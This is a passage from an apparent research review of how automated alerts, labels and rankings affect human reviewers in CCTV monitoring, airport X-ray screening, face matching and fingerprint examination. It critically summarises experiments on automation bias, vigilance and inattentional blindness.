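*Hotspot* (Nguyen, Feng and Liu, 2015) tested whether a better screen layout could help people cope with an unreliable detector. Fourteen people from a university campus, none with surveillance experience, watched 16 videos at once and clicked on any that showed an important event. The videos were two-minute animations of a road junction seen from above. An important event was a man in a black suit and hat, a person dropping a bag, or someone straying onto the grass. Other figures did similar things that didn't count, such as pretending to drop something. Each event lasted five seconds.

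Each participant used three versions of the system. One had no alerts, and another drew a red box around anything a simulated detector picked out. The third, called Hotspot, also copied the videos with alerts into a small area in the middle of the screen, so that people didn't have to search the whole display for them.

The researchers set the detector's errors themselves. On its sensitive setting, it flagged 39 of 42 important events in a busy scenario and raised 27 false alerts, for a recall of 93% and a precision of 59%. In a quiet scenario, it flagged all 18 important events and raised 12 false alerts. On its less sensitive setting, it missed more than half of the events in both scenarios.

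People found significantly more events with either kind of alert than without alerts, whichever setting the detector was on. On the sensitive setting, people using plain red boxes found 52% of the important events in the busy scenario and 68% in the quiet one. People using Hotspot found 59% and 86%, though only the improvement in the quiet scenario was statistically significant.

These rates are well below the detector's own. In the quiet scenario, every important event had a red box around it, so clicking on every box would have found all 18, but people using the plain version still missed about six. In the busy scenario, a new alert appeared every 1.8 seconds on average, and participants said that other events started and ended while they were looking at false alarms. So they couldn't pay attention to all the alerts, which is a different problem from trusting them too much.

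Automation bias would have appeared as clicks on harmless videos with a red box. Wrong clicks made up 13.9% of all clicks without alerts, 10.5% with plain boxes and 8.6% with Hotspot, but the differences were not significant. These results are only mildly reassuring, because the share of wrong clicks can fall while their number rises. For example, going from 45 correct and 5 wrong clicks to 60 correct and 6 wrong lowers the share from 10% to 9.1%. The analysis also combined wrong clicks on videos with and without boxes, so it doesn't give a separate count of commission errors.

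Nguyen and colleagues also removed two of the 14 participants because about 21% of their clicks were wrong, which suggested to the researchers that the two had not taken the task seriously. One of them made most of these wrong clicks with the plain red boxes. That person may have been careless, but strong automation bias would produce much the same errors.

### More hits and more mistakes

Ameen, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Security Systems*, did find more mistakes when software helped people. They recruited 30 students and residents at Iowa State University, randomly divided them into two groups, and gave one group a training session. Four days later, everyone watched a 20-minute video of a crowd without help. They pointed to any abnormal behaviour that could disturb the people walking and described it aloud. Two weeks after that, they did the task again with a detector marking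 abnormal behaviour in the video.

| Average change with the detector | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | +14.5 | +18.3 |
| Mistakes | +8.6 | About +1.6, not significant |
| Response time | −1.8 seconds | −1.1 seconds |
| Confidence, out of 100 | +22 | No significant change |
| Trust, out of 100 | +15.7 | No significant change |

The figure of 1.6 comes from the differences between the groups. About 63% of the untrained observers' additional responses were correct. The increase in both hits and mistakes suggests a looser criterion for calling behaviour abnormal, though the detector may also have pointed people to events they hadn't noticed. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to know how many harmless behaviours people could have mistaken for abnormal ones. It is a concern that the untrained observers felt surer of their decisions while making more mistakes.

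The size of the benefit is doubtful because everyone did the unaided session first and apparently watched the same video both times, so some of the extra hits could come from memory or practice. Practice explains the extra mistakes less well, because the trained group also watched twice and made few additional mistakes. But a statistically significant rise in one group and a non-significant rise in the other don't prove that the groups differ. The paper also gives no error rate for the detector, so observers may have made some of the extra mistakes on their own rather than by accepting wrong alerts.

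The task also differed from judging suspicion. Ameen and colleagues drew on earlier work that classed sitting, running, walking against the crowd and wheelchairs as abnormal, so an observer could correctly report a wheelchair without judging whether anyone was acting suspiciously.

Results from novices may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field, and when other studies of that kind did find the bias, the evidence was much weaker. The survey suggests that many participants, particularly those recruited online, had little incentive to check the machine's recommendations. Professionals have better reasons to check, and the next experiment tested them on their own job.

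### An explosives detector that marks the wrong place

At some airports, software draws a red frame around any part of an X-ray image that might contain explosives, and a screener decides whether the alarm is right. The software can mistakenly frame part of a harmless bag, or a harmless object in a bag that has a gun or knife somewhere else. Researchers call the second error a *miscue*.

In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (2025), Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues tested how miscues affect professional screeners at an international airport. The paper's highlights list 115 participants, but its method section lists 112. The researchers excluded six of the 112 for incomplete trials and seven for unusually low detection rates, leaving 99.

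Each screener judged 534 realistic colour images of cabin bags, with up to 15 seconds for each. Of these bags, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. To reject a bag, the screener had to click on the object she considered a threat. The simulated detector correctly framed 48 of the 64 bombs and put another 32 frames in the wrong place, so its precision was 60%. It classified 91% of all the bags correctly.

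These figures were the same for everyone. The researchers varied only where the 32 wrong frames fell, and randomly assigned each screener to one of three groups:

| Group | Wrong frames on harmless bags | Wrong frames on gun bags | Wrong frames on knife bags | Share of wrongly framed bags with a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
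| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 | 50% |

The researchers told all the screeners how often the detector was right and warned them about both kinds of error. The screeners then practised on 66 images with feedback, using a detector that made the same kinds of error as the one in the test.

The share of knives missed was about eight percentage points higher in the groups that had miscues than in the group that had only false alarms. Huegli and colleagues call this difference substantial in terms of security risks, although the statistical effects were small. The effect was smaller for guns, which are easier to spot, and the only significant difference was between the false-alarm group and the group with both errors. Screeners in all three groups found between 90% and 93% of the bombs. Even if they found every bomb that the detector had framed, they must also have found at least about ten of the 16 that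 it had missed, so they were clearly not relying on the machine alone to find bombs.

### Why agreement doesn't explain the missed knives

A screener who believed a wrong frame would make a commission error by clicking on the framed object and rejecting the bag. At a real checkpoint, a colleague would then search the bag further and might well find the knife, so screeners who blindly agreed with the frames could have caught some of these knives by accident.

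But the screeners recognised most of the miscues. They accepted far more of the correct frames than of the wrong ones, and the group that had only miscues accepted the fewest wrong frames. A screener who missed a knife had probably looked at the frame, correctly decided that the object inside it was not a bomb, and cleared the bag without searching the rest of it well enough.

In the miscues-only group, every wrong frame was on a bag with a gun or a knife, so screeners who rejected a frame could have concluded that there was a weapon elsewhere in the bag. The researchers hadn't told them this, but they could have noticed it during practice. A person who used the evidence perfectly would have found more knives than the false-alarm group, but these screeners found fewer. Huegli and colleagues think the screeners in the miscues-only group may have partly learned to search again after a wrong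 frame, because the group with both kinds of error did slightly worse.

Distrusting the detector didn't protect the screeners either. Their average trust in it was about 3 on a scale of 1 to 7 and did not differ significantly between the groups. Radiologists who mistrusted their software had similar trouble with prompts on mammograms. A prominent frame draws attention whether or not the viewer believes it. The screeners may also have stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame, as people sometimes do after finding one target.

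This account is still an inference, because the researchers didn't record eye movements. Response times didn't differ significantly between the groups, which doesn't confirm the account or rule it out. A screener who stops searching early should answer faster, but the time she spends examining the frame could cancel that out.

The size of the effect is also puzzling. Only half of the knife bags in the miscues-only group had a wrong frame. If the frames did no harm on the other half, an overall loss of eight points means a loss of about 16 points on the bags with miscues. In the group with both errors, only a quarter of the knife bags had a wrong frame, so the same calculation gives about 32 points. It is hard to see why a miscue would be twice as harmful there. Mixed errors may have also disrupted the screeners' search of other bags, or chance may explain part of the difference between groups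 of only about 33 people.

The effect could be larger at a real checkpoint, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In the experiment, 24% of bags contained a threat, compared with 2% to 4% at airports, including the artificial threats that airports insert to keep screeners alert. An earlier experiment by Goh and colleagues, which used students and greyscale X-ray images, found a much larger effect. Participants missed most of the targets when the software gave a miscue.

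The software's hit and false-alarm rates were the same in all three groups, so a control room that chose software based on those rates would learn nothing about this problem. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, which tested military operators looking for undersea threats, likewise notes that the type of false alarm may matter as well as the rate.

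Camera footage may be more vulnerable than X-ray images. The image of a bag stays still for up to 15 seconds, while a man climbing a fence may be gone before the reviewer has finished checking a rucksack flagged by the system. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag that triggers an alarm for a further search and having screeners inspect the image as well. That would be difficult in a control room where most alerts call for no response, as in the French trial.

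### The missing test of suspicion labels

There seems to be no published experiment that puts a label such as "suspicious behaviour" on randomly chosen surveillance clips and measures how reviewers' judgements change. The same gap exists for the written descriptions that vision-language models, which produce text from images or video, can now supply with an alert.

The closest recent work is *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (Zhou, Park and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a tool in which such a model picks out and explains events in video from patrol robots, and interviewed nine public safety professionals about it. The professionals reported less manual work and greater confidence with the explanations, but worried about false alarms and privacy. A persuasive explanation could raise confidence even if it was wrong, and interviews can't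 show whether the added confidence was justified. The researchers also did not randomly assign the explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations influenced anyone's verdict.

The project produced material that a proper experiment could use. Zhou and colleagues filmed 20 patrol videos with 22 actors, half by day and half by night, and labelled the events in them. The events came from a list of 38 types drawn up with police officers, which includes a category for suspicious or unusual behaviour. An experiment could also use the simulated control room that Hodgetts and colleagues describe, where participants monitor six camera feeds and researchers script the time and place of each incident.

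*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes a procedure that experiments on automated alerts could follow. People judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and judged again. The advice was accurate or inaccurate and came with high or low confidence, so the researchers could see how each combination changed people's first answers.

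A version for surveillance video would show CCTV operators short clips of staged incidents and similar harmless scenes. The researchers would randomly assign each clip no label, a plain box, a factual label such as "person beside parked cars for ten minutes", the label "suspicious behaviour", or a paragraph written by a model. Comparing the factual label with the suspicion label would show whether the word "suspicious" itself affects operators' verdicts. The researchers would tell a separate group how often the labels were correct, to test whether people shift their verdicts further than that rate justifies.

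Half of the operators would record a first judgement before seeing the label. The rest would see the label from the start, as they would at work, because people who have already made a judgement may be reluctant to change it. All of them would decide whether to pass the clip on, rate their confidence and describe what the person in it did, while a tracker recorded their eye movements. Some of the model-written paragraphs would include a false detail, such as a man putting something in his pocket. If operators later reported seeing him do it, the text would have changed what they thought they saw as well as their willingness to pass the clip on.

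Real street footage would also be useful, even if the correct answers were unknown, as long as the researchers claimed only to measure how labels influence reviewers. *Looking for trouble* describes an earlier experiment in which Howard and colleagues used their joystick measure while people watched four CCTV clips at once. If labels were added to the clips, the joystick record would show whether viewers' suspicion rose as soon as the label appeared or only when the person on screen did something odd.

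The experiment could be fairly small. Suppose a suspicion label raised the share of harmless clips that operators pass on from 20% to 30%. An experiment would need about 290 judgements of harmless clips with the label and 290 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Thirty operators could supply these by each judging ten labelled and ten unlabelled clips, though somewhat more judgements would be needed because those by the same person are not independent. Control rooms could release the operators during paid working hours, as the airport did for the more than one hundred screeners that Huegli and colleagues tested.

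## Experiments with face and fingerprint matches

Whoever compiles a face-matching test knows whether each pair of photographs shows the same person. Researchers can therefore randomly label the same pair "same person" for some participants and "different people" for others, and work out whether the label changed participants' sensitivity, their criterion or both.

Matching strangers' faces is also hard enough that a label can influence people's decisions. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, cite error rates of 10% to 20% with good photographs taken in favourable conditions, and above 30% with more realistic ones.

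### One pair of faces, two labels

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, ran the cleanest version of this experiment. (John Howard works on biometrics in Maryland and is not the Howard of the Manchester joystick study.) They had 376 paid volunteers judge 12 pairs of faces on paper. The volunteers rated each pair from −3 (absolutely certain the faces belonged to different people) to +3 (absolutely certain they belonged to the same person).

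One group saw only the faces. The other two also saw a verdict on each page, "same person" on a green background or "different people" on an orange one. The researchers told one of these groups that the verdicts came from a computer and the other that they came from a human. For each pair, half of the people saw "same" and half saw "different", so the labels were right half the time and contained no information. The researchers dropped 33 people who misjudged pairs of celebrity faces, which left 343.

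| Label on the pair | Answered "same" when it was | Answered "same" when it wasn't | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The criterion here is a distance from the neutral point in standard deviations, and higher values are stricter. The equivalent values of β, the required likelihood ratio, are about 1.06 after a "same person" label and 1.45 after a "different people" label. The labels were worthless, so no shift was warranted, but the shift was small and would have been about right for labels that were correct 54% of the time.

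An earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann found a similar bias towards the label, and they suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces. If so, labels should reduce sensitivity. Howard and colleagues conclude that they didn't, because the confidence intervals for d′ overlapped. Sensitivity could still have fallen slightly, but a second measure of it, which covers all possible cut-offs on the rating scale, also barely changed. Howard and colleagues' explanation, that the labels moved the criterion, fits the results better.

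Across the 12 pairs, the labels shifted judgements by an average of 0.39 of a step on the scale, and the shift was statistically significant for six pairs. The paper's summary describes a shift of a full step, but that is true only around the middle of the scale, where someone might move from "not sure" to "somewhat certain".

The labels influenced answers equally whether they supposedly came from a person or a computer. Beforehand, though, 18% of the people asked about other humans had said they did not trust them to identify somebody, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to go along with any earlier verdict, and a reviewer might be influenced just as much by a colleague's opinion.

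### A very accurate system and a less accurate team

In five online experiments with members of the public in the UK, Carragher and Hancock tested how people use good labels, which an experiment with worthless labels can't show. Participants first judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then judged another 84. In this second set, the aided groups saw "Computer says: same" or "Computer says: different" under each pair, and control groups saw a message that the computer was offline.

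The verdicts came from a real face recognition network that had classified all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers reversed its verdict on some pairs to give people errors to catch. In the first four experiments, they chose pairs whose similarity scores were closest to the network's threshold for declaring a match.

| Condition | System alone | People alone | People with the system | Coin flip |
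|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| 1b: verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| 2a: good system, accuracy disclosed | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% | 84.8% |
| 2a: poor system, accuracy disclosed | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% | 64.4% |
| 2b: good system, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| 2b: poor system, accuracy not disclosed | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 65.4% |
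| 3: system wrong on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 3: system wrong on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% | 83.5% |

The last column shows the midpoint between the system's accuracy and that of people alone. A person who settled every disagreement with the system by flipping a coin would average this accuracy.

People gained about 7 to 10 percentage points from every good system, while the control groups hardly changed. But the team never matched the system's own accuracy. It did about as well as the coin flip or slightly worse, much like the people in the simulated baggage-screening task. Other strategies can produce the same average, so this doesn't prove that anyone was settling disagreements at random.

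Most of the loss came from rejecting correct advice. In the first experiment, the system was right on 82 of the 84 pairs and participants knew its accuracy, yet they got about 14 pairs wrong. Even if they accepted both of its wrong verdicts, they must have overruled about 12 correct ones.

They also accepted wrong verdicts. In the first experiment, on the pairs that the system got wrong, people were less accurate than unaided people were on the same pairs, by about 5 points when the faces matched and 15 when they didn't. Those figures come from only four pairs, two of each kind, so the sizes are uncertain. The last experiment is more convincing because each aided group saw 8 wrong verdicts and different participants saw the same pairs with correct verdicts.

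That experiment was meant to show that people working with the system could outperform the system alone. For one group, the researchers put the system's eight errors on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly by themselves. A participant who accepted all 76 correct verdicts and used her own judgment on the other eight would have scored over 99%. The actual average was 82.9%, below the 90.5% that participants would have scored by accepting every verdict. Accuracy on these easy pairs fell when the system's verdict was wrong, and it fell further on hard pairs with wrong verdicts, as one would expect if people rely on the system when they are unsure.

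Reassuringly, people who used the poor system, which was right only 54.8% of the time, did no worse than before. Participants in one version knew how bad it was, but in the other the researchers told them only that it would be correct on "most" trials, so they must have worked out from the faces not to rely on it much. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people noticed it failing on pairs they could easily judge themselves.

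The systems did not shift people's average criterion compared with the control groups. This is consistent with the Maryland result, because a system that gives "same" and "different" verdicts equally often shifts people's criterion in both directions, and the shifts cancel out in the average. Researchers have to analyse the two kinds of verdict separately to detect these shifts.

One weakness of the experiments is that the wrong verdicts were artificial. A real system may fail on pairs with some peculiarity, such as a strange shadow, that makes the error easier or harder for a person to catch.

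### Harder pictures and less time

The machine's decision influences people more as the task gets harder. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022), people's ratings moved further towards the algorithm's decision when a mask hid the lower half of the face than when the face was unmasked.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 adults in the United States 78 pairs of faces, removing each pair after two, five or ten seconds to make the task harder. Participants recorded their own answer, saw the verdict of a simulated system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer.

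The system helped at all three speeds, and it helped most when people had the least time. As in the older experiments, people using the system were still less accurate than the system alone. When the system was wrong, people's final answers were less accurate than their first ones at all three speeds. Making an independent judgement first did not stop some participants from following the system and switching from a right answer to a wrong one.

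However, the faces had already disappeared by the time the system's verdict appeared, so participants who disagreed with it had only their memory to go on. Reviewers of recorded footage can replay the clip, so the experiment more closely resembles watching a live feed when the person in question has already left the shot.

The effect of time pressure may also be less robust than the title implies. Hua and colleagues had run the experiment before with an easier set of faces and found the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant, despite a large sample. They think participants were too good at the easier test for the system to help much. This explanation is reasonable and fits the evidence from masks, but they chose the harder test only after seeing the first result.

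In most of these tests, half of the pairs showed the same person. Far fewer than half of the people a border officer checks are impostors, and the proportions in a control room are similarly lopsided. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) examines this situation and concludes that the software helps people with rare mismatches but can also bias them.

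### A match score or a criminal record

Investigators who search a database for a face get a list of candidates, often with scores and sometimes with personal details. Stewart and Kukucka tested both kinds of information on 149 adults recruited online. Each participant did two simulated searches, supposedly to compare two facial recognition programs. Each search showed a surveillance image of a real criminal suspect and three candidate faces. The candidates were all lookalikes the researchers had found online and presumed innocent, so the right answer was always "none of them".

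In one search, the candidates came with confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, one candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. The scores and biographies were randomly assigned to the faces. Participants rated how similar each candidate looked to the suspect from 1 to 7, then chose the man they believed had committed the crime or said that none had.

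| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

Ratings changed by a full point from the lowest score to the highest, but identifications were spread almost evenly across the scores. The criminal record changed the ratings by only 0.4 points compared with Coast Guard service, yet the candidate with the record received half of the identifications in that search.

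The first result is flawed because the experiment can't separate the effect of a candidate's score from the effect of its position. The candidate with the score of 98 always came first on the page, the 90 second and the 84 third, and people may rate the first face more generously. The identification result is also uncertain. Only 110 people chose somebody in that search, so the true share choosing the top-scored candidate could be from about 26% to 43%, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of scores on identification.

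The biographies don't have the same flaw, since the researchers shuffled them independently of the faces' positions. Stewart and Kukucka consider two reasons why the biographies affected the final choice more than the scores did. A story may influence people more than a number. Or the difference may come from the race of the faces, because most participants were white, and the search with biographies used black men while the search with scores used white men. People find faces of other races harder to match, so bias can affect their choice more.

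The wording of the question suggests another explanation. Participants had to say who committed the crime, and they might reasonably have thought that a convicted robber was more likely than a coastguard to have committed a robbery, whatever their faces looked like. Such an answer would be reasonable as a judgement about guilt, but the convictions would have biased what was supposed to be a judgement about faces. An investigator who already knew about the convictions and treated the answer as a face match would count the convictions twice.

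By the same reasoning, people should have chosen the man in prison least often, since he had a perfect alibi, but they chose him slightly more often than the coastguard. The researchers suspect that inattentive participants noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates. That is likely, because only 21 of the 149 participants passed the attention check as originally planned. The researchers kept everyone in the analysis.

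Overall, 74% of participants wrongly identified someone in the search with scores, and 57% did so in the search with biographies. These figures don't measure the effect of the added information, because no group saw the faces without it.

### Fingerprint examiners on ordinary casework

The best evidence from professionals is older and concerns fingerprints. An automated fingerprint identification system compares a mark from a crime scene with a database and returns a ranked list of the most similar prints, which an examiner then compares with the mark. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, put test lists into the normal work of 23 qualified examiners. The examiners did not know they were in a study, so the results avoid a common objection to laboratory experiments, that people behave differently when nothing is at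 stake.

The researchers used 160 marks of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. Most lists did not contain the matching print, as in real searches. When a list did, the researchers put the match at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom, and varied its position between examiners. In the main experiment, only the matching print moved, and the other candidates apparently stayed in the order that the software had given them, although accounts of this work, including Stewart and Kukucka's, describe the lists as shuffled.

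Examiners looked significantly longer at the same matching print when it was at the top of the list. This is the strongest result because the print's position was random and nothing else about the comparison changed.

The effect on errors is much less clear. Examiners failed to identify 502 of the 1,832 matching prints, or 27.4%. They missed 26.2% of those at the top of the list, 28.3% near the top, 31.3% near the bottom and 26.3% at the very bottom, and the differences were not significant. Dror and Wertheim found that quick comparisons were associated with more misses, especially when the match was below first place. They conclude that examiners look more briefly at prints lower on the list and therefore miss more matches. That may well be right, but nobody assigned the viewing times at random, and an examiner may also be quick because the print is poor and she has already decided it doesn't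 match.

Examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly of the first or second candidate. In 37 cases they had identified more than one print on the same list, which suggests that they clicked the wrong button. The remaining 12 were still concentrated near the top, possibly in part because the top candidates were the most similar to the mark.

Dror and Wertheim reject that explanation because examiners sometimes chose a wrong print near the top when the real match was further down. This doesn't rule it out, because a close resemblance can fool an examiner even if a better match is lower on the list. And once the researchers removed the probable clicking errors, no such cases remained in the longer lists and too few remained in the shorter ones to show a significant effect.

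Two follow-up experiments with new prints reordered whole lists and stretched the range of the scores. Reordering raised the odds of missing the match by about 47% in the first experiment but made no significant difference in the second. Stretching the scores had no overall effect on misses in either. Examiners clearly spend their time according to the software's ranking, but the evidence that this makes them miss matches is mixed.

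Experience with the software doesn't seem to solve the problem. Carragher and Hancock describe an experiment by White and colleagues in which people had to pick a face from eight candidates chosen by a commercial recognition system. Passport officers who used such software every day got more than half the trials wrong, as did students. Stewart and Kukucka cite a comparison in which misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators and students equally. They also mention some evidence that professional face examiners are more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which should prevent some false identifications.

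Both 2025 experiments tested members of the public. They show that the main results of 2020 and 2022 hold for novices, but they don't update the fingerprint results, which came from a database of just over 3,000 sets of prints. A search through tens of millions would return many more near-identical prints from different people, which might mislead examiners more easily.

### From matching a face to judging behaviour

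These experiments apply most directly to face-match alerts, including the live ones that some police forces use. A reviewer checking an alert for suspicious behaviour has to interpret what someone is doing rather than compare faces, so whether each finding applies to those alerts has to be considered separately.

The shift in criterion should carry over to reviewers judging behaviour in camera footage, and if anything it should be larger there. It appeared whether the source was a human or a machine, and it doesn't seem to depend on anything special about faces. It also grew when the picture was harder to read, and a few seconds of street footage at night is harder to read than a passport photograph.

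Alerts would also influence reviewers in only one direction. The face-matching software gave the label "different" as often as "same", but a reviewer with a shortlist never sees a clip labelled "harmless". The fairest comparison is therefore between the "same person" label and no label in the Maryland experiment. With the label, hits rose from 70% to 72% and false alarms from 19% to 25%. The same changes across the 270 French alerts would mean about 15 more false alarms and less than one extra hit. Unlike the Maryland labels, real alerts contain information, so some of that shift would be justified.

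The effect of ranking on viewing time should also carry over to a queue of alerts sorted by score, because it concerns how people divide their effort across a list. A reviewer near the end of a shift would probably spend less time on the clips at the bottom than if the same clips had been at the top.

A criminal record could distort judgements of behaviour more than face matching. People can agree that a man's convictions have no bearing on what his face looks like, but it is much harder to say whether they should affect how a reviewer interprets him stopping beside a parked car. An officer and a defence lawyer might disagree about whether the record is relevant context or a source of prejudice.

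The finding that labels don't change sensitivity may not apply to camera footage. A label such as "concealing an object" could change how a reviewer interprets an ambiguous movement and make her worse at telling real events from harmless ones. The face experiments would not have revealed this effect, because the words "same person" don't tell anyone what to see in a still photograph.

The face experiments also don't show that reviewers should defer to the software more. People rejected correct answers when they overruled a system that was 97.6% accurate, but most of the French alerts called for no response.

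Reviewers of "suspicious behaviour" alerts may also be worse at recognising a poor system, because they rarely see an obvious failure. The people who used the 54.8% system could see it fail on faces they found easy.

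## Watching many screens or reviewing a shortlist

Participants in the X-ray and face experiments always had the relevant picture in front of them. In a control room, somebody first has to decide which footage a person will look at. The staff can divide the screens among themselves, or software can pick out clips for a reviewer to check. People watching screens miss what happens on the cameras they aren't looking at and much of what happens on the ones they are. A reviewer with a shortlist misses every event the software doesn't flag and some flagged events that she wrongly dismisses.

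### Ninety minutes of watching

Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, tested 42 full-time CCTV surveillance operators, then 31 students with no surveillance experience. Both groups watched a 90-minute video and had to detect four types of target behaviour. Donald's (2011) doctoral thesis, *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance*, which used the same data, separates the operators into 29 surveillance specialists and 13 generalists, who were control room staff doing surveillance.

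| Average per person | Novices | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, first 30 minutes | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Targets found, second 30 minutes | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Targets found, last 30 minutes | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Share of all 18 targets found | 43% | 44% | 60% |
| False alarms in 90 minutes | 6.7 | 20.8 | 13.5 |

Participants found half of the targets on average, although every target was visible. They also raised about 12 false alarms for every 9 targets they found, so people raise false alarms as well as software. This video had 12 targets an hour, whereas *Gaze-aware support for security surveillance* (Marois, Lafond and Tremblay, 2026) cites an estimate that an operator in a local police station might encounter one critical incident every four days. With events that rare, false alarms would probably make up a much larger share of what operators report.

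According to Donald, most research finds that the vigilance decrement starts 20 to 35 minutes into the task. The novices and generalists fit that pattern, but the specialists kept up their detection rate for an hour and then found significantly more targets in the last half-hour. They may have learned to pace themselves, or employers may have chosen them because they were already good at this kind of work. Nobody assigned people to these jobs at random, so the results can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

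Klein and Feltmate (2025) explain in *The vigilance decrement*, a historical review, that detections can fall because people become worse at seeing targets (lower sensitivity), because they become less willing to report them (a stricter criterion), or both. The generalists' false alarms dropped from 10.0 in the first half-hour to 5.8 in the second, roughly in proportion to their hits. That looks more like a stricter criterion, and a score combining hits and false alarms did not change significantly over time in any group.

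*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found only four studies in real-world settings among 608 indexed studies of the vigilance decrement. One of the four reported a decrement among radar operators after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and after 45 minutes of searching for aircraft. Another found no decrement among 16 radar operators.

These results therefore make it hard to justify a rule that moves everyone to another task after 20 minutes. *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, which analyses the same 73 people as Donald's thesis, reports that they drifted in and out of the task in different ways. In *Applying psychological science to the CCTV review process*, a report for the UK Home Office, Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008) recommend short, regular breaks that reviewers start themselves. Such breaks suit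 these individual differences, and the advice applies equally to checking alerts and watching screens.

### How many scenes one person can watch

Some control rooms give operators up to 50 screens to monitor at once, and one operator can be responsible for as many as 175 cameras, according to studies that Hodgetts and colleagues review. In experiments on divided attention, performance already declines when people monitor four scenes at once. Switching cameras also takes effort, because the operator has to work out who is in the new scene and what they are doing.

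It may be better to limit the amount of visual information than the number of screens. Hodgetts and colleagues describe an experiment by Stainer and others in which more visual information led to poorer detection, whether it was in one scene or spread over several. A single view of a crowded concourse may therefore be harder to monitor than several views of an empty fence. Participants also detected relevant targets better than less important ones, and this gap widened as the number of scenes grew, so people with more to watch seem to concentrate on what they think matters.

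Operators may also avoid the problem by not trying to watch everything. In another study by Stainer's group, trained operators spent more time looking at a single camera view, which they had chosen to put on a separate screen, than at the display with many scenes. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that the operators were predicting where crime was likely. This can work well if the predictions are good, but the control room studies of the 1990s give reason to doubt operators' choices of whom and what to watch.

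### Missing an event in plain view

A person watching just one screen can still miss what is on it. *Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something unexpected but clearly visible while attending to something else. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014) tested for it in 84 infantry personnel who regularly monitored CCTV and 87 students and university staff who had never done so.

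Everyone watched one good-quality colour video of an alleyway and described anything suspicious aloud, as if to a colleague at the scene. A woman arrived with a bicycle, people pushed each other, and she took part in an apparent drug deal while somebody stole the bicycle. About 30 seconds into this, another woman appeared at the back of the scene for nine seconds. In one version she put a parcel on the ground and left. In the other she wore a pirate hat and an eye patch and had a parrot on her shoulder.

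| Failed to notice and correctly describe her afterwards | With the parcel | As a pirate |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry personnel | 61% | 76% |
| Novices | 50% | 81% |
| Everyone | 55% | 79% |

Experience made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence about professionals than it sounds, because the soldiers averaged only about 250 hours of monitoring, or roughly six weeks of full-time work, and had done it in military settings rather than alleyways. But the finding agrees with a study that Näsholm and colleagues cite, in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla in the scans.

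Some of the people counted as missing the woman with the parcel had seen something, and one described "a man with a saxophone". When the researchers accepted any mention of a figure in the background, the share who had missed her fell from 55% to 24%. However, the running commentary is closer to what a control room needs, and 70% of participants did not correctly report her in it. Some may have seen her but been too busy describing the drug deal.

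Half of the participants saw a 43-minute version of the video, in which very little happened before the fight, and half saw a version of under two minutes. Those who saw the long version weren't significantly more likely to miss her. Näsholm and colleagues suggest that people may have relaxed during the dull part and concentrated again when the action started. Noticing her may depend on where a person's attention is at that moment, so even a well-rested operator could miss her while looking at the stolen bicycle.

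In a pilot test, all 20 people told to look for the parcel or the pirate found their target. An accurate alert for an abandoned parcel would help a reviewer in the same way, by telling them what to look for. But software set to detect parcels would never flag the pirate, whom about one in five viewers noticed and correctly described without any warning.

### What each arrangement catches

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the number of cameras. Suppose a town has 200 cameras and events are equally likely on all of them. Then

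share caught by watching = (views attended to / all cameras) × share noticed on those views

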